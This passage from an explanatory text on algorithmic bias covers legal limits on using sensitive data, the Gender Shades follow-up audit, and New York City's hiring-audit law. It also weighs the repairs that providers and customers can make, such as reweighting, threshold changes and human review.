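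The strongest evidence that training data caused a bias comes from changing the data, retraining the model and testing it again with everything else the same. Customers cannot do this with a rented service, so their audits can rarely prove that the data is the cause.

### Using sensitive data to find bias

To compare groups, an auditor has to know who belongs to them, and the law often restricts that information. Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation forbids organisations from processing data about race, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The article doesn't cover sex or age, so the European bank in the example could compare men with women more easily than it could compare ethnic groups.

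Asking for consent has drawbacks too. The people who agree to give their race may differ from those who refuse, and job applicants may feel they have no real choice.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, but only if this was strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not work. Providers had to limit who could see the data, not share the data with other organisations, and delete the data after correcting the bias. The permission did not cover customers using the systems. Orrick reported that the amendment of July 2026 extended the legal basis.

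In the United States, lenders generally may not ask applicants for their race or sex, although mortgages are an important exception. Auditors sometimes estimate race from surnames and addresses instead, and mistakes in these estimates tend to hide bias. Suppose a lender's true error rates are 5% for group A and 15% for group B, the groups are the same size, and the auditor assigns 20% of each group to the other by mistake. The measured rates will be 7% and 13%, so a gap of 10 points will look like a gap of 6.

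These rules protect people from the misuse of sensitive records, but a company that doesn't collect them can also avoid finding out that it discriminates. One compromise is to have a separate auditor hold the data and give the company only the results for each group, though someone still has to collect the data.

### Do audits change anything?

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) measured what happened after Gender Shades, a study that found large errors in services that guess a person's sex from a photograph. Microsoft, IBM and Face++ received the results in December 2017, and the study named them when it was published the following February. IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the results, and Microsoft and Face++ did so after about 190 days.

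In August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini tested the services again on the same photographs, which nobody had shared with the companies. For each service, the table shows the gap between the highest and lowest error rates among the groups.

| Named company | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Microsoft | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |

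Most of the improvement was for darker-skinned women, whose error rates fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Accuracy on lighter-skinned men hardly changed because it was already almost perfect.

Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first study had not named. Amazon got 31.4% of darker-skinned women wrong and Kairos 22.5%, similar to the named companies' error rates a year earlier. This suggests that public exposure encouraged the named companies to improve, but it doesn't prove it. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may also have improved, from even higher error rates. The named companies may also have been developing new versions before they saw the results.

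The second test also left out any photograph in which a service found no face. An audit that does this can miss a serious failure, because a service that cannot find someone's face is no use to that person.

New York City has tried to make audits routine. Its Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote unless the tool has been audited for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit, as Mayuga (2025), who heads the department that enforces the law, told the city council.

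The audit must report an impact ratio, which is the share of a group that the tool selects divided by the share it selects from the group with the highest selection rate. If the tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio. It also doesn't require the audit to report error rates, so a tool could select equal shares of men and women, choose the men well and the women almost at random, and still get a ratio of 1.

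Enforcement has been weak since it began in July 2023. The state comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed it in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the department found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found 17 possible cases among the same 32. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that the department handled complaints inconsistently and did little to look for violations itself. The department has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

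A newsletter from the comptroller, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), reports that the department struggled to spot violations when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post their audits. Applicants who don't know that software screened them have no reason to complain. An employer that thinks the law does not cover its tool will also post no audit, and outsiders can't tell this apart from a violation.

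Gender Shades chose which companies to test and published the results itself, while New York relies on employers to come forward. The comptroller's findings concern missing or faulty audits, so they don't show whether the law has made any hiring tool less biased.

### Repairs that only the provider can make

The provider can collect new data, give existing examples different weights or change what the model predicts. The first example, in which an employer hired only 2 of 20 applicants from women's colleges but 40 of 80 from other colleges, can illustrate how these repairs differ.

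More records of the same kind would only teach the model the old preference more precisely. New data can help when a group has too few examples, but the number needed can rise steeply. In one experiment described earlier, quadrupling the number of animal pictures halved the part of the error that depended on them. If that pattern continued, a provider that started with 1,000 pictures would need 4,000 to halve that part of the error and 16,000 to halve it again. The Federation of American Scientists expects better data to reduce bias in face recognition but not to eliminate it in the near term, partly because other causes are harder to control.

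Reweighting costs much less because it uses the data that the provider already has. In a common version, each example gets the weight

weight = (group's share × label's share) ÷ share of examples with both

The employer hired 42% of all applicants, and 20% of applicants came from women's colleges. The two hired from women's colleges are 2% of the data, so each gets a weight of 0.20 × 0.42 ÷ 0.02, or 4.2. Each of the 18 rejected gets a weight of about 0.64. With weights calculated the same way for the other applicants, the hiring rate in the weighted data is 42% for both kinds of college, and scoring women's colleges lower no longer improves the model's fit to the data.

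This repair is good if the two sets of applicants were equally able. Otherwise, it would remove a real difference and make the predictions worse. The model also has only two successful applicants from women's colleges to learn from, and each now counts more than four times.

Providers can instead limit unequal treatment during training, either by adding a penalty for it to the loss function or by setting a fairness constraint that the model must meet. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (Das, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) found that constraints were the most common repair in the 204 software projects it covered, and that developers struggled to work out what fairness meant for their own project. A penalty or constraint has to be based on a particular measure of fairness, so providers still have to choose between conflicting measures.

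Of these repairs, only changing the target addresses a model that predicts the wrong thing. In the hospital software, a label that combined health and cost reduced the excess illness among Black patients by 84%. This took little extra work because the records already included diagnoses. The employer would first have to measure how well people do the job, and it would have no such measurements for the applicants it rejected.

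### Repairs that the customer can make

Das and colleagues note that repairs to a model's outputs suit outside services, because they need no access to the training. The simplest repair is to move the threshold. The bank could accept lower similarity scores, which would let in more older women but also more impostors. Lowering the threshold only for older women would close the gap in wrong rejections, but it would also make them the easiest people to impersonate and expose them to more of the fraud.

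Raising a shared threshold reduces false positives in every group but increases missed cases, as in the dispute over the British police database. It does not always make the groups more equal. When ProPublica counted only the highest COMPAS scores as high risk, Black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely as white ones to be wrongly marked high risk, compared with nearly twice as likely at the lower threshold.

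Separate thresholds can work very well if the customer knows each person's group. In the earlier example of the employer's test, a threshold of 0.5 for group A and 0.3 for group B would eliminate every error. But American law forbids employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests for different races or sexes.

A cruder method changes some decisions at random until the groups have equal results. Suppose a lender's model approves 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 40 of 100 from group B. Approving a random 20 of the 60 rejected applicants from B makes the totals equal. If 45 of those 60 would default, about 15 of the 20 new borrowers will default, and chance will decide which of the 15 applicants who would repay get a loan.

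#### Human review

People can correct a model's mistakes if they have information that the model lacks. The bank could offer every rejected applicant a video call in which staff ask questions and check the passport. With 100,000 honest applicants a year and an error rate of 1.9%, the model would wrongly reject 1,900 people. Ten-minute calls with them would take about 320 hours, plus the time spent on impostors.

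Human review is much less reliable when reviewers look at the same evidence as the model. The Federation of American Scientists points out that face recognition software is often more accurate than people, and that it makes its mistakes on hard cases, which people may also get wrong. By March 2026, at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States had been linked to false matches, and most of those arrested were Black. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police detained her for 11 hours over a carjacking, although they had video showing that the suspect was not pregnant.

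The Federation therefore recommends detailed rules on when staff may use a match and what else they must establish first. Such rules are quicker to introduce than a better model, but the police cases show that they work only if someone enforces them.

#### Changing supplier or doing without

Bias can differ greatly between suppliers. In August 2018, a customer that moved from IBM to Microsoft would have cut the gap between groups from 16.7 points to 1.5. In *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, one system's false match rate was 8.7 times as high for the worst-off group as for the best-off, while the ratio for seven openly available systems was about 3. But a lower ratio does not guarantee fewer errors, and rival services often fail on the same people. A customer that switches also has to pay for a new audit, choose a new threshold and rebuild its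 software around the new service.

The remaining choice is not to use such a system. Regulators banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years after its staff wrongly accused customers and, because of a false match, searched an 11-year-old girl. But a ban also prevents beneficial uses. Police in New Delhi used face recognition to identify almost 3,000 missing children, and investigators have used it to find trafficking victims. The Federation therefore favours restricting it only where the likely harm outweighs the benefit.

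Critics of bias audits raise the more basic objection that an accurate system can still be used unjustly. Suppose a chain of shops has software with the same false alarm rate for every race, but installs it mainly in Black neighbourhoods. Most of the people it wrongly flags will be Black, and auditors who test the software will find nothing wrong with it. If a government uses face recognition to track a persecuted minority, collecting more photographs of that minority will make the system more accurate and the persecution worse.

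The objection is sound, but accuracy still matters. Fewer false matches would have spared Woodruff and others an arrest, whatever one thinks of police searches. The objection does mean that an auditor has to examine the decision as well as the model. Chouldechova observes that the effect of a risk score depends on how people use it. A court that jails people with high scores punishes every false positive, while a court that uses the same score, with the same error rates, to offer help with housing or addiction gives those people a benefit.
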